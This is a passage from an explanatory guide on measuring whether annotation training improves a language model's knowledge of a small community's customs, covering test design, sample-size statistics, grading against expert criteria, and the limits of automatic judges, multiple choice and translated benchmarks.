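| New situations involving customs in the training data | Whether the model learned the custom or only the wording |
| Other customs of the same groups | Whether anything carries over to customs missing from the training data |
| Customs of groups that the project did not cover | Whether the change is specific to the groups it did cover |
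| General tasks, such as arithmetic and summarising | Whether training damaged other abilities |

The first two sets should give different results. A model cannot learn from data about harvest meals how many days after a death the Kutai hold a ritual, so a small gain on the second set is not a failure. Retrieval should produce almost no gain on the second set unless the store happens to contain an answer.

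The third set is a control. Suppose the score rises by 12 points for the Kutai and by 7 for the Sasak, who do not appear in the training data. Only about 5 of the 12 points would seem to come from knowledge of the Kutai. The rest may come from learning the question format or a habit of giving more specific answers. If the Sasak score falls, the model may be applying Kutai customs to other groups.

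Dev and colleagues divide cultural intelligence into three abilities that a single score would mix together: detecting that a request depends on culture, working out whose culture it concerns, and giving a good answer. The project can write a question for each. One might name a Kutai meal, and another might mention only "a village meal in Indonesia", where a good answer says that customs differ. A third could ask for the boiling point of water, to check that the model doesn't bring the Sultan into an answer that has nothing to do with culture.

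The instructions, search setting and grader should stay the same for both rounds. Community members can then compare the old and new answers in random order, without knowing which is which. If the answers were equally good, reviewers would prefer the new one about half the time, so they would need to prefer it in at least 33 of 50 pairs for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nobody who wrote the training entries should be a reviewer. Reviewers should also be able to object to a correct answer that reveals something the community wants to keep private.

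### How many questions a test needs

When a project asks the same questions before and after training, some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The gain is the difference between the two shares. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

questions needed = 7.85 × share of answers that change ÷ gain²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Suppose 15% of the answers improve and 10% get worse. The gain is 0.05 and the share that changes is 0.25, so the project needs 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = **785 questions**. Larger gains need far fewer:

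| Gain | Questions needed if 25% of answers change |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 |
| 10 points | About 200 |
| 20 points | About 50 |

If the rounds before and after use different questions, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 questions in each round. Showing that the Kutai gain exceeds the Sasak gain by five points would take about 1,570 questions for each group, because both gains are uncertain.

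These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. If the project writes five questions about each custom, a model that is wrong about a custom may fail all five. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same custom, the project needs 2.2 times as many questions (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1,730 questions on 345 customs.

McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. With 785 questions, about 118 answers would change from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. The test statistic is the squared difference between these counts divided by their sum, 39² ÷ 197 = 7.7, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

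Published tests vary widely in size. In Miao and colleagues' study of measurement units, each average comes from 3,672 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The Nigerian part of CulturalBench has 22 questions, so one answer changes the score by about 4.5 points.

Few groups as small as the Kutai can supply 785 questions, but they may not need that many. Fifty are enough to show a large improvement, such as when a model could describe hardly any of the customs before training and can describe most of them afterwards. Detecting a five-point difference matters more when comparing two training methods or checking for damage to general abilities, and public tests of general ability have thousands of questions.

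### Grading against experts' criteria

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025) describes one way to grade open questions. The benchmark has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include journalists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu actor.

For each question, an expert also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. A Kutai expert might give five points for telling a visitor to wait for the oldest guest, three for mentioning that the Sultan goes first at Erau, and two for saying that people sit on the floor. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria would score 7 out of 10.

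The grader needs little knowledge of the culture, because the expert has supplied it. But the grader can miss errors that the expert did not foresee. For example, an answer could get full marks for meeting all three criteria even if it also recommends a gift that the hosts would find insulting.

IndQA is large enough to track progress for India as a whole but has only about 190 questions per language. By the formula above, the smallest gain a right-or-wrong test of that size could detect is about ten points. Partial credit may make IndQA's scores somewhat steadier. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because the questions differ.

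### Questions set in everyday situations

CulturALL, released by Lin and colleagues in April 2026, tests models on practical situations. It has 2,610 items on 16 topics in 14 languages, and each is a question with a short, objective answer. The question writers had to leave out any hint that would let a model answer without cultural knowledge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored highest, at 44.48% with web search. Limiting its reasoning to 128 tokens lowered its score to 39.27%, but GPT-5 scored about 37% at every level of reasoning effort. A low score can have several causes, because annotators could make easy items harder by replacing a famous place with an obscure one or by combining two questions into one. A model may fail a combined question even if it has both facts.

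The items are also less local than the coverage suggests. There were only 15 volunteer annotators, and those who handled Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese volunteers who had studied the languages. The Japanese specialist had lived in Japan for one year. Other items began as posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The researchers found the posts with Chinese search terms, and GPT-4o then translated them and drafted questions. Such posts probably reflect what Chinese visitors and residents notice. Japanese was among the harder languages, but the questions may be as responsible for that as gaps in the models' knowledge of Japan.

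### Questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI kept a question in IndQA only if most of its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) gave unacceptable answers. This leaves room to measure progress, but it biases two comparisons. OpenAI acknowledges that it puts its models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, which were not used to select questions. It also makes OpenAI's later models look better against its earlier ones, because most of the earlier ones had to fail a question for it to be included.

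Some of that improvement can be due to chance. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. Researchers ask each question once and keep the 50 or so it gets wrong. Its score on those questions is zero, but if they ask them again, it will get about half right without any further training.

Lin and colleagues used three models from 2024 to find items that were too easy, and annotators then tried to make those items harder. The researchers also dropped the items that every set-up got right. The 44.48% is therefore a score on difficult items, and the same model would do better on an ordinary sample of everyday questions.

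An annotation project has the same problem because it looks for questions its model gets wrong. **After choosing the questions, it should run the untrained model on them again and use the second result as the baseline.** In the example above, the baseline would be about 50% instead of zero.

### Thin and thick errors in long answers

People also use models to write speeches, invitations and stories, tasks that don't involve a precise question. *TALES*, the November 2025 study of AI-generated stories about Indian life, had 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories set in a place they knew well. They marked 2,925 misrepresentations, about 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more misrepresentation than those set in cities of over a million.

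Counting errors can reward a model for being vague. The researchers therefore also counted cultural details, such as dishes, clothes and rituals:

| Model | Errors per story | Cultural details per story | Details misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% |

Llama made the fewest errors per story, but Gemini included nearly twice as many details and got a smaller share of them wrong. Annotators also found Gemini's stories easier to relate to, rating them 4.1 out of 5 and Llama's 3.3. Only one person read each story, so the counts depend partly on how strict each reader was.

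The researchers turned the marked errors into direct questions to find out whether the models lacked the knowledge. On average, models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. They often had the right information but failed to use it in a story. A project's test should therefore include a few writing tasks, such as an invitation to a *beseprah*, even if the model does well on direct questions.

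Some errors in such writing are hard to check. *JuICE* (May 2026) distinguishes thin errors, which break a rule of the language or contradict a verifiable fact, from thick errors, which depend on what something means to local people. In one example, a story set in Indonesia mentions the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, but Indonesians associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies, so it gives a cheerful scene the wrong mood. Jasmine also bothered an Indian reader in a focus group for *TALES*, but because the story mentioned it so often that it became a cliché.

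Other thick errors include elements that do not belong together and the absence of something any local person would mention. To collect errors, the researchers had models write 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two local people and two models separately marked the errors in each text. People then checked all the marks and kept the 7,470 errors that every checker agreed on. Thick errors made up 46.5% of those found by people, 24.0% of those found by GPT-5.1 and 39.1% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro.

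### What an automatic judge misses

A model used to grade a test with thousands of answers can miss many of the errors that people would find. In *JuICE*, no model judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The best judge at locating errors was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an F1 score of 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.50. A judge's mark counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a recorded error.

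The F1 scores may slightly understate the judges' performance, because the list of recorded errors is incomplete and some apparent false alarms may be real errors. A second human reader would also miss some of what the first one found, so 100% is not a realistic target. The difference between types of error is clearer, with the six best judges catching 38–69% of factual errors about culture but only 19–31% of cases where important context was missing.

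High accuracy can hide this weakness. When asked to judge whether individual sentences contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but caught only 24% of the faulty sentences. Most sentences had no errors, so a judge that approved nearly all of them could still score well.

A weak judge can also report progress where there is none. Suppose it catches 60% of thin errors and 25% of thick ones. Before training, a set of answers has six thin errors and four thick ones, and afterwards it has two thin and eight thick:

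- Before: 6 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.25 = 4.6 errors found
- After: 2 × 0.60 + 8 × 0.25 = 3.2 errors found

The judge's count falls by 30%, but the total is still ten. This could easily happen if training teaches a model the right names for things but not when they are appropriate.

Better instructions help a judge model a little. Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each type of error raised the share it caught by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, but it also raised more false alarms. Giving it examples of only thin errors made it worse at finding four of the five types of thick error. A project that uses a judge model should therefore include examples of thick errors from its own community in the prompt.

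The project should also check the judge against people. Members could grade 100 answers, half from before training and half from after, and the project could compare their grades with the judge's separately for each half. If the judge's grades exceed the members' by more in one half than in the other, its estimate of the gain is wrong. It is safest to use the judge for narrow criteria like IndQA's and to ask members about tone, fit and omissions.

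### Multiple choice and translation

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) measures how much multiple choice inflates a model's score by asking the same questions with and without options. The researchers wrote 296 questions from Igbo community sources, and a native-speaking linguist graded the open answers to 59 of them. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its open answers were fully correct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

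Both models are old, and the test probably exaggerates the gap. Some wrong options are easy to reject without knowing anything about the Igbo, such as the one in which resources must go into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". The open version also required the model to explain the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences, which made it harder. Only one person graded these answers, so a lenient grader might have given quite different results. But even if the true gap is half as large, multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to the answers a user would receive.

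The same linguist's grades are further evidence against automatic judges. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other models, its grades agreed closely with the linguist's on language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12), where they were too high.

Uzor and colleagues also tried to test regional knowledge by telling models to answer as someone from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo states. The scores differed by at most 0.6 points. But each question had the same correct option for both states, so a model with perfect knowledge of each would have shown no difference either. Testing local knowledge requires questions whose answers differ from place to place, such as who eats first in Tenggarong and in Melak.

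Translating an English test takes little effort, but the translation keeps the original's subjects. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on translated versions of MMLU, a large exam-style test in English, and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order. The ranking from the Swedish translation was close to the ranking from Swedish university entrance and professional exams (0.89), but less close to the ranking from a test about Swedish people and events (0.51).

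Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the researchers also tried to predict each model's score on the original tests from its size and its reading ability in the language. Adding its score on the translated exam explained another 12.8% of the variation in the Swedish exam results, but did not significantly improve predictions for the Swedish facts test. That may be partly because the facts test was the only one with open questions. Either way, a translated exam is a reasonable check on general ability after training, but a poor test of local knowledge.

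Translating questions into English can cause problems too. When Lin and colleagues replaced CulturALL's original questions with English translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8.08 points, perhaps because the translations lost clues about the culture.

### Names mistaken for cultural knowledge

A story can seem local because its characters have local names. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (August 2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues examined how much of the apparent cultural content of models' writing depends on such clues. Twelve models wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Another model extracted cultural markers, such as place names, foods and festivals, and rated how relevant each was to the three cultural contexts. On average, the markers seemed most relevant to the culture associated with the story's language.

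The researchers then tested how well a program could recognise the original language from the markers alone:

| Version of the marker | Language recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names hidden | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Much of the difference between the three sets of markers therefore came from wording and names. The remaining 55.8% is still not a measure of cultural understanding, because hiding names also removes real knowledge, such as the word *beseprah*, which R1 failed to produce. The evidence also covers only the 6.6% of stories and reports that contained a suitable marker, and the automatic relevance ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

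The finding still matters because a model trained on a small dataset may learn to mention Tenggarong and the Sultan in every answer. A judge, or a reviewer in a hurry, might mistake these mentions for knowledge. To check, the project can replace the names in the old and new answers with neutral words and ask members whether the advice would still be right at a Kutai meal. "Wait until the oldest guest starts" is still useful without any names, unlike "This cherished tradition brings everyone together," which isn't useful even with them.

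### Published questions and newer models

Leaked questions are a limited problem when a project compares the same model before and after training. If a question was in the model's original training text, the model had the same advantage both times, though the high starting score leaves less room for improvement. Leakage matters much more when a new model replaces the old one. Lin and colleagues and the *JuICE* researchers have both put their data online, where it can leak into a new model's training text.

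Writing questions from scratch reduces the risk that a model was trained on their content, but doesn't remove it. Uzor and colleagues point out that well-known proverbs in their test may appear in training text. The project should keep at least half of its questions unpublished. Sending these to a commercial model also gives them to its provider, so the project should first check whether the provider is allowed to keep or train on them.

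Published scores tend to lag behind the models. Among the newest is a result for Claude Fable 5 in *PUMA* (2026), an August 2026 benchmark of Polish images and documents. Its average was 78.0, compared with 61.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. The average includes reading documents, so the scores for images are more relevant here:

| Images of | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| History and culture | 62 | 76 |
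| Contemporary life | 36 | 62 |
| Geography and environment | 62 | 85 |

Models improved most on contemporary life, but it remained their weakest subject. Poland is far better documented than the Kutai, a small ethnic group in Borneo, so these gains don't show how much newer models have learned about the Kutai.

General language scores can't replace tests of local cultural knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' undated *Hindi Language*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 94 and GPT-5 scores 91 on the Hindi reasoning index, which leaves little room for improvement. But OpenAI reported in November 2025 that its models still had substantial room to improve on IndQA. Local testing may become more regular. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that the research group AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks launched an evaluation platform in August 2026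 that covers cultural appropriateness, speech, safety and legal reasoning.

A small project can retest models itself if it records the exact model version, date, instructions and grader with every score. When a new model comes out, the project should test it on unpublished questions before paying for more annotation.
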